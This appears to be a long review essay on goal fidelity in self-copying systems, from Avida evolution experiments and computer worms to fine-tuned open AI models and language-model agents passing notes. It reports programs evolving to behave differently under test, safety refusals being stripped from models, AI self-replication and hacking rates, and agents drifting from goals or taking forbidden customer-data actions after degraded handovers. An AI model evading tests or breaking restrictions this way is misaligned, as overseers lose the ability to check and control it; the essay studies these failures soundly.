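Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used these rewards to test whether complex abilities can evolve. They started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but do nothing else. A program could speed itself up by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The two simplest functions doubled its speed. The hardest, EQU, which outputs a one wherever the bits of two strings match, multiplied its speed by 32. These factors were multiplied together, so a program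 that performed all nine functions received about 34 million times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In one that Lenski and colleagues examined closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the function.

One can estimate how long EQU would have lasted without its reward. Avida miscopied one instruction in 400, so all 35 survived a copying about 92% of the time (0.9975³⁵). Without selection, and if no later mutation restored the function, more than half of the descendants would have lost it after eight generations. But EQU lasted until the end of the experiment, more than 10,000 generations later by the ancestor's generation time, because selection removed the mutants that lacked it. In terms of Eigen's condition, *sQ* was about 32 × 0.92 ≈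 29, far above the required 1. (This calculation ignores insertions and deletions, which would make losses more frequent.)

Rewards did not protect the simpler functions nearly as well. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed at least one function the parent had performed. Those functions earned rewards too, but EQU earned more. In the population the researchers studied closely, the mutation just before EQU had removed one of the simplest functions and cut fitness by more than half. When they reversed this mutation in the first EQU program, EQU disappeared, so that program needed the harmful mutation to perform EQU. The lineage eventually regained its lost functions and performed all nine.

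Lenski and colleagues then evolved ten populations under each of 36 reward schemes that left one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded. EQU appeared in 124 of these 360 populations (34%), compared with 46% under full rewards, but the difference was not statistically significant. EQU appeared at least once under every scheme, so no particular simpler function had to be rewarded for it to evolve.

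When only EQU earned a reward, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though these populations tried more variants than the fully rewarded ones, on average about 21 million compared with 12 million. Selection did not preserve the simpler functions, so the mutations behind them never accumulated into a program that could perform EQU. The result concerns how an ability arises rather than whether it can be kept. An EQU program placed in that environment would still have earned the 32-fold reward and could presumably have kept the function.

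Rewards can also help several functions persist side by side. The magazine Discover (2005) describes a later version of the experiment in which Ofria limited the supply of numbers for the programs to work on. The reward for a task then shrank when many programs performed it, so different specialists could coexist. EQU evolved in every trial, in about a fifth of the time.

### Survival of the flattest

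Under Lenski's rewards, a program that performed EQU almost always beat one that didn't. When two types differ less in speed, the faster one may lose if its offspring are more easily damaged. Claus Wilke and four colleagues tested this in Avida and reported the results in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001). They evolved two populations from each of 40 different ancestors, in identical environments but with a mutation rate four times as high in one as in the other.

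In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart from the high-mutation population. The researchers had the two programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won at low rates, but in all 12 cases the slower one won once the rate was high enough.

The slower programs won because mutations did less damage to them. Caltech's account of the experiment compares the faster programs to a high, narrow peak, where a small step leads to a steep fall in reproduction, and the slower ones to a lower, flatter peak, where a small step changes little.

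An example with invented numbers shows where the outcome switches. Suppose the fast type makes 1.5 copies in the time the slow type makes one. Of the mutations that can hit the fast type, 80% are fatal and the rest are harmless, while only 40% are fatal to the slow type. If mutations strike independently, the numbers of surviving copies are:

| Average mutations per copy | Fast, fragile type | Slow, robust type |
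|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The two are almost equal at one mutation per copy, and above that the slow type does better.

High mutation rates favour programs that keep reproducing after a mutation, whether or not they keep their goals. A coding agent that works equally well with or without the customer-data rule is robust to losing it, as von Neumann's machine is to changes in D, and because of this robustness its lineage can lose the rule.

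A lineage can also become less vulnerable to mutation by shrinking its genome. In *Evolution of genome size in asexual populations*, Gupta, LaBar and colleagues (2015) let Avida programs evolve for 200,000 generations at six mutation rates. Programs at the higher rates had shorter genomes and performed fewer functions. When they raised the rate from the lowest to the highest halfway through, long programs shrank and ended up with fewer functions on average.

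Robustness does help preserve a goal if the spare code supports the goal itself. Removing instructions one at a time suggested that one of the EQU programs needed only 17 for the function, fewer than the 19 in the shortest version that Lenski and colleagues could write by hand. The test missed some of the code that contributed to EQU because that code was redundant. A mutation in one of the redundant parts would leave the function working. But EQU earned a large reward, and without one, the redundant code would decay too.

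### How unrewarded functions disappear

A function that is no longer rewarded can disappear because selection no longer maintains it or because selection acts against it. Elizabeth Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski studied such losses in a 2007 paper, *Ecological Specialization and Adaptive Decay in Digital Organisms*. Ostrowski's dissertation, *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, examines both causes in Avida and in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

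Mutations damage a neglected function, nothing removes the damaged programs, and the damage spreads by chance. Biologists call this mutation accumulation. The more code a function needs, the faster it is lost. At the copying accuracy in the EQU experiment, half of all descendants would lose a neglected 35-instruction function in about eight generations, and a five-instruction function in about 56.

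The other cause is antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a mutation improves one trait and harms another. In Avida, a mutation might change an instruction that an unrewarded function needs so that it serves a rewarded one instead. It might also remove unrewarded steps that use processor time. In either case, programs without the old function reproduce faster, so the loss spreads much faster than it would by chance.

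To tell whether a function was lost through neglect or selection, researchers have to examine the mutation that removed it. Avida can record every mutation between an ancestor and its descendants, and researchers can run the programs from just before and just after the loss to measure how fast each reproduces. If the two reproduce equally fast, neglect is the likely cause, but if the later program is faster, selection favoured the mutation. A harmless loss can also spread because a helpful mutation occurs in the same program, so it is also useful to restore the function in a later program. If this doesn't change how fast the program reproduces, the function itself was not a burden.

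A program can lose a function through neglect, when copying errors damage it and selection does not remove them, or through selection against it, when programs without the function leave more offspring. In the Price equation, neglect falls under the transmission term and selection against the function under the covariance term. More accurate copying helps mainly against neglect, because a single mutant without the function may be enough for selection to start a takeover.

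Both causes can also affect living organisms. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, discusses them in Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli*, whose populations have lived on glucose in a simple environment for more than 50,000 generations. Traits the bacteria don't use there can decay through mutation, or because a change that helps on glucose does harm elsewhere.

Other programs can also cause selection against a function. Experimenters later added parasites to Avida, which live inside a host program and use some of its processor time. Fortuna and colleagues explain that a parasite can infect a host only if the two perform at least one task in common, so a host can become resistant by losing a task.

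One might try to protect an unrewarded goal by making it share code with something the program needs, so that damage to one would also harm the other. This protection may not last. In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015) found that even strong overlap between the code for different functions in Avida usually didn't constrain evolution for long, because new mutations allowed selection to get around it. A safer way to keep a function is to make reproduction depend on it. The benefit can go to relatives rather than to the program that does the work, as in an Avida experiment on reproductive and working cells.

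### Why selection favours accurate copying

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) found in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* that lineages evolve more accurate copying, as one might expect given how much loss mutations cause, but that this can leave them worse off in the long run.

The researchers first fixed the mutation rate at each of 15 levels, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per program per generation, and ran 50 populations at each level for about 15,000 generations. Final fitness was highest at about 4.6 mutations per program. Adaptation in this environment was therefore best at a rate that, if mutations are independent, leaves only about 1% of copies exact.

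Next, they let each program's mutation rate evolve. The rate ended up far below the best rate of 4.6, whether it started at 0.001 or at 10. Populations that started at 10 passed through the best rate on the way down. On a logarithmic scale, average final fitness was 1.2 for populations that started at 0.001 and 4.6 for those that started at 10. Populations held at the best rate reached 14.5.

Clune and colleagues had programs with the mutation rate that was best for long-term adaptation compete against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The programs without mutation won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so accurate copying gives an immediate advantage. The rare improvements that make mutation worthwhile take longer to appear, and the mutating programs died out first.

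How long a lineage waits for its next improvement depends on whether it must first pass through less fit forms, known as a fitness valley. In a simplified version of Avida, the researchers could control these valleys. Mutation rates evolved to nearly the best level when there was no valley or only a narrow one, but again fell far below it when the valleys were wide.

This is partly good news for goal fidelity, and it agrees with the prediction in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that replicators which can switch off mutation will benefit from doing so. But selection favors accurate copying because it protects the ability to reproduce, whether or not the lineage still has its original goal. If a lineage of coding agents loses the customer-data rule in generation 20 and evolves perfect copying in generation 30, it will pass on the version without the rule from then on.

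### Different behaviour in a test environment

Ofria once tried to stop his programs from adapting. Whenever a program mutated, he tested it in a separate environment and killed it if the mutation was beneficial. Discover reports that the programs kept adapting anyway, finding new ways to process numbers and copying themselves faster.

It took Ofria some time to find out why. The numbers in the test environment differed from those in the main one, and the programs had evolved to respond to the difference. In the test, they stopped processing numbers, which Ofria described as playing dead, so their improvements didn't show and they survived. Back in the main environment, they processed numbers again and collected the rewards.

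This happened without the programs having any concept of a test. Suppose two mutants have acquired the same rewarded function. One performs it whatever numbers it receives, so the test reveals the improvement and Ofria kills it. The other performs it only with numbers like those in the main environment, so it passes the test and then reproduces faster than its neighbours. The screening removes the first kind of mutant each time it appears but lets the second kind spread.

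Behaviour that depends on surroundings is not unusual in Avida. An overview by the International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL) describes programs in changing environments that evolved to sense which environment they were in and run different code in each.

A similar problem could arise if the software company screened new coding agents with invented customer records that all had the same unusual format. An agent that left only those records alone would pass. Using real records would remove that clue, but the test server might still differ from a production server in other ways. Screening can then make the agents look more and more uniform in the test while their behaviour at work keeps changing.

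Ofria's story also appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018). They collected first-hand accounts of digital evolution producing results that researchers hadn't expected, and chose 32 from 90 submissions. The collection shows that evolution can defeat a test in this way, but not how often it does, because they chose the accounts for being surprising.

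### From evolving programs to agents with goals

The controlled experiments provide stronger evidence than anecdotes. Lenski and colleagues reversed an earlier harmful mutation and the EQU function disappeared, which showed that EQU depended on that mutation. Clune and colleagues gave competing programs identical code and changed only their mutation rates. Both groups repeated their main experiments 50 times, so they could distinguish a regular effect from chance in one lineage. Nobody can run such experiments on the history of a biological species, and running them on large language models would be expensive.

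The exact figures depend on how people designed these worlds. Ray chose a language in which random changes often leave a working program, whereas in ordinary machine code they almost never do. Lenski's rewards doubled with each step in difficulty, and a flatter scale might have preserved a different set of functions. How long a coding agent's rule would last can't be estimated from how long EQU would last without a reward, because computers can copy the agent's files almost without error.

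A larger difference is that no program in Tierra or Avida represents a goal that it could compare with its offspring's code. The mutations are also random and mostly tiny. Lenski and colleagues could trace the origin of EQU through 111 steps because 103 of them were single mutations and the rest were double or triple mutations. If a coding agent trains a successor from scratch, all the weights are new, so there is no single changed instruction to find and reverse. Researchers would have to look for the change of goal in the successor's behaviour or in its parent's choices during training.

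## Self-copying software and model families outside the laboratory

Evidence about software in everyday use is patchier than evidence from Avida, and people usually start collecting it only after something has gone wrong. Still, engineers have reconstructed several cases in which copies changed or did something their author hadn't intended. The record for open AI models is much larger because developers who modify one often name the model they started from.

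### The Xerox worms

In the late 1970s, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center wrote useful programs, called worms, that copied themselves onto idle computers. The centre had more than 100 networked machines, many of which ran only memory tests at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a worm as a set of segments, each running on a different machine and storing the number of machines the worm should occupy. If a segment stopped responding, the others found another idle machine and sent it a copy of the program they were running.

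Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight as a test. By morning, dozens of machines had crashed. When someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon loaded itself and the machine crashed again. Shoch and Hupp suspected, but couldn't confirm, that a copy of the worm had been corrupted while moving between machines, so that its start-up code no longer worked.

A corrupted copy could do this much damage because a segment needed its start-up code only once. If the code was damaged after it had run, the segment would keep working, but every copy it sent out would crash. In von Neumann's 1949 design, a parent with such an error builds one machine that cannot reproduce, and the line ends. The worm instead kept trying new machines, because each crash left it short of its target number of segments.

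The researchers couldn't tell which machines still held working segments, and some were in locked rooms. They had built in an emergency stop, a network message that made every segment quit. The message worked, though it left about 100 dead machines around the building.

A worm could also outgrow its limit without any copying error. Suppose a worm of two segments ran on machines at opposite ends of a network cable, and someone disconnected the cable in the middle for a while. Each segment would wrongly register the other as dead and find a new partner. After the reconnection, four machines would be running segments, even though each segment's stored goal was still the correct number, two.

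Shoch and Hupp made the worms more stable by having segments exchange more information and check it for errors. They also wrote a separate "worm watcher" program that could shrink or stop a worm that grew too large. After the test period, the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

One restriction on the worms, that they not write to users' disks, seems never to have failed. The researchers had left out the code for operating a disk, and although an error can easily delete a prohibition, it is very unlikely to result in a working disk driver. The founder of the coding agents had similar protection while its account couldn't open the customer database.

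### The Morris worm

In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that he wanted to spread widely without attracting attention. The Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, *United States v. Morris* (1991), describes how he tried to limit the number of copies. Morris knew that several copies on one computer would slow it down and eventually crash it, so the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy before adding another. But he worried that programmers would keep the worm out by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one.

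The effect of this exception depended on how often copies tried to infect the same computer. Every seven attempts on an already infected computer would add about one copy. Extra copies would have done little harm if they accumulated slowly, because the worm didn't survive a shutdown and computers typically shut down every week or two. But Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003) reports that one machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts in seven and a half hours, which would add about 32 copies if the machine already had the worm.

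In Spafford's slightly different account of the rule, one worm in seven became "immortal" and never checked for others, which was probably the main reason machines became overloaded. He cites estimates that the worm affected 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5% to 10% of the internet at the time.

The overload could occur without any mutation, with every copy carrying the limit and its exception exactly as Morris had written them. Comparing a late copy with the first would not have revealed the problem. The worm's goal fidelity was high in this sense, but even the first copy did not do what Morris wanted.

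Morris had no equivalent of Xerox's stop message. When he saw how fast the worm was multiplying, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Network monitors recorded the last infection attempts about a month later.

### Word viruses that changed by accident

Chess's *Mushy Mutating Macros* contrasts "brittle" machine code, which Ray had avoided in Tierra, with the "mushy" macro viruses of the 1990s. Macros are small programs stored inside documents, such as Microsoft Word files, and a macro virus is a set of macros that copies itself from one document to another. Chess attributes virtually all of the more than 70 variants of a virus called NPAD to simple corruption, in which copying errors overwrote part of the virus with garbage. About half of NPAD's 100 lines were payload, the part of a virus that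 does something other than spread. This code rarely ran, so damage to it didn't stop NPAD from reproducing, just as changes to D didn't stop von Neumann's machine from copying itself.

Bontchev's *Macro Virus Identification Problems* gives further reasons why macro viruses tolerated damage. Word interpreted macros as it ran them, so an error in a line that never ran had no effect. Many viruses instructed Word to skip lines it couldn't execute. Virus writers also often pasted the same copying code into several macros, probably out of laziness, so a virus could lose one macro and still spread.

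The Rapi virus lost macros because of a bug in its code. When a user saved a document in one particular way, Rapi failed to copy some of its macros. The reduced version soon lost more, leaving a third version that copied itself without further loss and put three macros in an infected document instead of seven. The magazine Virus Bulletin (1999) calls a virus "devolved" if it has lost macros in this way but can still replicate. Rapi's payload macro played no part in copying but survived every stage because the bug happened not to affect it.

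Antivirus software sometimes created new virus variants. The Dzt virus, for example, had two macros. If it infected a system that already had the Concept virus, one of Dzt's macros replaced a Concept macro with the same name. A removal tool that knew only Concept and identified macros by name would then delete that macro along with the rest of Concept, leaving Dzt's other macro, which could replicate by itself.

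Other viruses picked up code their authors never intended them to carry. CAP's creator tried to prevent this by putting a percent sign in the description of each of the virus's macros and having CAP copy only macros with that mark. But if a macro without a description replaced one of CAP's, Word kept the old description, so the foreign macro carried the mark and spread with the virus. Bontchev warns that such a macro could make a previously nondestructive virus destructive. A coding agent that checked only for the label "includes the customer-data rule" could fail in the same way. If someone replaced the text under the label, the agent would keep passing on the replacement.

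Another virus, Cebu, copied every macro it found in a document. One user tried to detect it with ScanProt, a set of antivirus macros from Microsoft, and Cebu spread ScanProt's macros through his documents as well.

Selection could act on these variants only if some spread better than others. In a hypothetical example from Chess, a widely used antivirus program recognises only one of Dzt's two macros, so a copy that has lost that macro escapes detection and spreads more widely than the complete virus. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) describes two real cases of variation: a randomly corrupted version of the CIH virus that most scanners missed, and thousands of macro-virus variants that an error in Word produced. To show that selection then made some of these variants common, someone would have had to count the copies each one left.

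Even so, Iliopoulos and colleagues found that malicious software had evolved very little by itself. Attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007, and as far as the researchers knew, people had designed all of them. Many viruses altered their own code each time they copied themselves, but only to look different, and their behavior stayed the same. Chess likewise expected the most significant new macro viruses to come from people who wrote them deliberately.

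Iliopoulos and colleagues give brittleness as one reason older malware evolved little. They cite research on digital organisms suggesting that complex functions evolve best when 10% to 40% of mutations are harmless. Ordinary PC machine code tolerates changes to only a fraction of a percent of a program. Text-based agents tolerate changes easily, so the low rate of evolution in older malware is weak evidence about them. Researchers disagree about how close AI is to evolving without human control.

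### Family trees of open AI models

People make most of the copies of today's open AI models. A developer downloads a model, fine-tunes it (trains it further, usually for a particular task), and uploads the result, which other people may modify again. These lineages fit the breeder scenario of Müller and colleagues, except that thousands of people do the breeding without coordination.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine learning models. Developers there can tag a model with the model it came from, and the study used these tags to build family trees. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models in five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct descendants, but only two of those had descendants of their own. Some models in other families were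 nearly 40 generations from the first model. The trees leave out any relationship that a developer didn't record.

Laufer and colleagues measured how similar related models were by comparing the words in their metadata, which lists details such as a model's licence, task and languages. They didn't compare the models' weights or behaviour. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. More surprisingly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent.

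Random copying errors would make siblings less alike than parent and child. If every child changed 10 of its parent's 100 traits at random, it would match its parent on 90 traits, but two siblings would match each other on only about 81. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if they tend to change in the same ways. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the mutations are fast and directed. However, some of the similarity may arise because the same software filled in many siblings' records, as about 30% of derived models have documentation labelled as automatically generated. The researchers also acknowledge that changes to the website affect what developers report.

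The licences show how easily a rule can disappear from a lineage. In about 320,000 pairs of parent and child, 15% of the children had a different licence, and most changes went from restrictive or commercial licences towards more permissive ones. The licence of the Gemma models, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement. Yet the licences that most often replaced it, Apache 2.0 and MIT, contain neither provision. The Gemma licence therefore includes an instruction for its own inheritance, and many developers didn't follow it. If a licence had a 15% chance of changing at each step and never changed back, fewer than half of the fifth generation would still have it. (The original terms may still be legally binding, so some of these changes may breach them.)

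Base models tend to list many languages, while fine-tuned models tend to list only one or a few, usually including English. A model may still answer in French after its developer stops listing French, so a shorter list doesn't prove that the model has lost the other languages. A child model's card, the page that describes the model and its risks, is on average about half as long as its parent's. As a result, a developer several generations down may never read about a restriction that the first model's makers considered important.

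In the Price equation, all these shifts belong to the transmission term. Selection might add to them, for example if models with permissive licences had more fine-tuned descendants. Laufer and colleagues hypothesise that a preference for openness and a large market for English-language products may drive the shifts. Developers may also follow fashion, or choose a licence without much thought. Counting descendants could show whether selection also plays a part, but would not explain it. A model may have many descendants because a famous company released it, whatever its licence.

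### Whether safety training survives

Researchers have to test a modified model to learn whether it still refuses harmful requests, because metadata can't show this. Several did so in 2026. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) covers 32 open models from 13 families and concludes that later training and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, may systematically weaken safety. Fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to", according to the title of an earlier paper cited in *SafeGene* (2026), which proposes a reusable repair.

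A model's ancestry doesn't reliably predict its safety. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that models with the same base architecture but different later training often differed more in safety and usefulness than models from different developers. A company that picks a base model for its good safety record therefore can't assume that a fine-tuned version is as safe.

A model's safety can change even if its weights don't. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off, which changes how a model arrives at an answer but not its weights. The same study found that safety also changed between training stages of OLMo 3. That model has one branch that reasons at length and one that doesn't, but the branches also differ in training data and objectives, so comparing them can't show that training in reasoning caused the difference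 in safety.

Much of the safety loss in public models may be intentional. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines small models on Hugging Face, chosen by hand from those with many derivatives. Developers had further trained some of them for ordinary tasks such as writing code, but had trained others on harmful material or removed their refusals on purpose. An average over this sample therefore combines accidental and intentional safety loss. Because the sample isn't random, it also can't show how common either is across the site.

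Selection may do little to preserve safety in these families. If developers choose base models for their coding scores, a model gains no descendants by refusing harmful requests, so by Eigen's condition, selection won't maintain that behaviour. Developers who want an unrestricted model even favour versions that have lost it. Researchers could first test this by comparing safety scores with numbers of descendants among models of similar ability and popularity.

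## Experiments on goals passed between language-model agents in text

Whether a language model can copy itself depends heavily on the test. Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, gave each system ten attempts and reported successes. On RepliBench, a 2025 test suite from the UK's AI Security Institute, however, five leading models completed many component steps but posed no credible threat of self-replication. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that neither study shows sustained replication against realistic obstacles. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that success rates on vulnerable servers rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6 within a year, and from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4.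 *Self-Replicating Language Models* tested whether models could write a program that copies itself and whose copies do the same. Five of nine flagship models and two of seven mid-sized open models succeeded, but none of the 18 models that the researchers ran locally did.

These tests measure copying but don't show what goals the copies pursue. In most experiments on those goals, researchers pass text from one agent to another, such as instructions, notes or the record of an earlier agent's work. They don't retrain the model, so they can trace a change in behaviour to what an agent has read.

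### Goal drift in a simulated investment firm

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a fictional firm's share portfolio. They used the system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, to tell each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent could buy and sell shares at each step, which represented one quarter. The researchers had sorted the shares into two groups so that serving one goal meant neglecting the other.

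The researchers then pressured the agents to pursue the other goal, using emails from unhappy stakeholders and news about successful competitors, though no message ordered an agent to switch. For example, an agent with the emissions goal might read that pension funds needed higher returns. Such appeals, which drew on the models' training to be helpful and harmless, worked better than blunt demands.

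The researchers scored drift as the drop in the share of available money that the agent put into the right group, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. The score tracks the effective goal because it depends on what the agent buys, not on what it says about its aims.

All four models drifted when the system prompt just stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those with the emissions goal. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly in every case.

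It was not enough in a harder version, where agents had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few shares it should have sold.

Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents were just losing track of a distant instruction. When they replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, drift was mostly much lower. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. They conclude that agents tend to continue the pattern they find in their own record, but they call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. When they had Sonnet continue a record that GPT-4o mini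 had produced, Sonnet began to make wrong purchases.

### Taking over a weaker agent's record

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) built *Inherited Goal Drift* around this kind of takeover. They used the same investment firm and tested seven newer models or model variants, with ten runs per experiment. Their score describes the portfolio at a given moment, so an agent that corrects its mistakes can return to zero. If all the money is invested, the score is the fraction in the wrong group.

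Under direct pressure, the newer models held to the profit goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then had each newer model continue one of GPT-4o mini's drifted runs for ten steps, with the original goal still in the system prompt. Two further tests checked whether a model would adopt a new goal after 15 steps of pursuing the opposite one, and whether it would follow the system prompt over a contradictory user message.

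| Model | After taking over the drifted run | Adopts a new goal in the system prompt | Follows system prompt over user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to the goal | Yes | Always |
| GPT-5-mini | Returns to the goal | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Recognises the goal, recovers only partly | Yes | Seldom |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifts further | Yes | Seldom |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Recognises the goal, recovers only partly | Yes | More often than without thinking |
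| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Takes on some drift | No | Seldom |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifts further | No | More often than any model but the GPTs |

The stored instruction was intact in every takeover, but the record was enough to change how several models acted on it. Similarly, a new coding agent could receive the customer-data rule word for word, along with a log in which its predecessor opened customer files, and open customer files too.

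Some of the measured drift is less serious because a model that takes over inherits it with the portfolio. The model starts with a bad score and has to sell shares to improve it. In a version where GPT-4o mini first pursued a temporary emissions goal for 32 steps, most successors recognised that the goal was now profit and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the old shares. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of zero within ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model did worse in the first takeover test, where their own decisions generally increased the drift.

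The last column of the table gives little evidence that models that rank the system prompt above other text are better at resisting a bad record. Qwen3-235B was fairly good at following the system prompt over a user's instructions but still took on the drift in the record, while the thinking version of Gemini was poor at this and resisted the record better.

The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told agents to put insured patients first, but they were under pressure to treat the sickest first. Drifting from the assigned goal is hardly a failing here, but the experiment only measures whether agents keep it. Most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini; Qwen3-235B was the main exception. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. All takeovers in the main pressure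 test continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so the models might have ranked differently if they had continued another run.

### Notes from overworked agents

A successor often gets a short note instead of a full record. The essay *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes an experiment on what such notes pass on. In 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro played "Worker C", one of four workers on a text-processing team, and summarised a technical document. In half the sessions, the manager soon accepted the work and gave specific feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work through five or six rounds without explaining why. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's tone, and whether poor performers risked shutdown. Afterwards, the agents answered a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7.

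Agents that went through the repeated rejections were more critical of the system's legitimacy. The shift was only about 2% to 5% of the scale, but for Sonnet it was 0.6 standard deviations. Pay and tone had no large effect.

In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote a note of two or three paragraphs for a future instance in a different setting. New agents read the notes and then did the easy version of the job. On average, those who read notes from overworked agents gave survey answers that leaned the same way as the writers' answers, even though their own manager readily accepted their work.

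The notes mostly described the working conditions and rarely mentioned politics. One included the advice to "look for mechanisms of recourse or dialogue" in a new environment. An auditor who searched such notes for political opinions would find few, because the next model forms the opinion again when it reads about the experience.

The follow-up covers only one handover, and the essay itself calls it preliminary. Survey answers also have no consequences for an agent, and the experiment didn't test whether the readers worked less carefully or disobeyed anyone. Some agents' writing showed that they recognised they were in a study.

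### Why repeated rewriting changes a text

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied longer chains in which every agent rewrites the text it receives. They gave a model a human-written text, passed its output to a new instance with the same instruction, and continued for 50 generations. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. They tested six models on 20 starting texts and measured each version's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity.

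Texts that started out different often moved towards similar values, which the researchers call attractors. To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

If *s* lies between −1 and 1, applying the formula repeatedly gives values that approach *I*/(1 − *s*), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − *s*. For example, if *I* is 400 characters and *s* is 0.2, the attractor is at 500 characters. A text of 1,000 characters would shrink to 600 after one chain and 520 after two, while a text of 100 characters would grow to 420 and then 484.

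The pull arises because an instruction to rewrite always leaves some choices open, and the model fills them in with wording and content it tends to produce anyway. Each rewrite therefore moves the text in roughly the same direction. Random errors would partly cancel, but these changes add up, and the next agent can't correct them because it never sees the original. If each rewrite removed 5% of the remaining distance to the attractor, the effect of one rewrite would be hard to notice, but after 50 only about 8% of the original distance would be left (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08).

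The results fit this explanation. Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, and toxicity, which developers train models to avoid, had stronger attractors than the other properties. The effect of a single rewrite also poorly predicted the effect of repeated rewriting. On one task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first generation, but Llama3-8B's were much less toxic after nine generations.

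These were 2024 models, and their instructions didn't ask them to preserve a goal. In a more recent experiment, the agents had a reason to preserve content. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had chains of eight agents play small simulated worlds with hidden rules. Each agent played one life and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. That was enough space, since each world's designer had fitted all its rules into a note of that length.

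For the two strongest models, a fact that was correct in one note stayed correct in the next note 87% to 89% of the time. A fact missing from one note appeared in the next only about 15% of the time. By the eighth generation, most models' chains played about as well as a single agent with full memory did after four lives.

Most of this loss came from summarising summaries. Liu also let the writer of each note read the record of all earlier lives, keeping the same 300-character limit. In the worlds where the chains had lost most, this recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models. Giving the writer better instructions recovered little. Liu relates the result to the theory of iterated learning, which predicts that a chain drifts towards what the learners already expect when they see only their predecessor's output.

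Unlike a player, who can rediscover a lost rule by playing, a coding agent that never received the customer-data rule can't discover it by working on the code.

A prohibition can also lose its force while still appearing in the text. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied office tasks, such as exporting customer data, where an action lacked a required approval. A reviewing agent correctly identified the problem, a model wrote a handover, and another agent chose what to do. When the handover stated the restriction directly, no agent broke it. After simulated repeated summarising, 97.2% of handovers had lost or weakened the restriction, and agents chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. When handovers left the approval for the next agent to sort out, fewer lost or weakened the restriction (76.7%), but agents chose forbidden actions more often (60.8%).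 In one example, the handover described the missing approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline.

The agents at the end of the chain were mostly able to obey the restriction. When Sun and colleagues restored the full restriction to a set of damaged handovers that had led to forbidden actions 85.2% of the time, the rate fell to zero.

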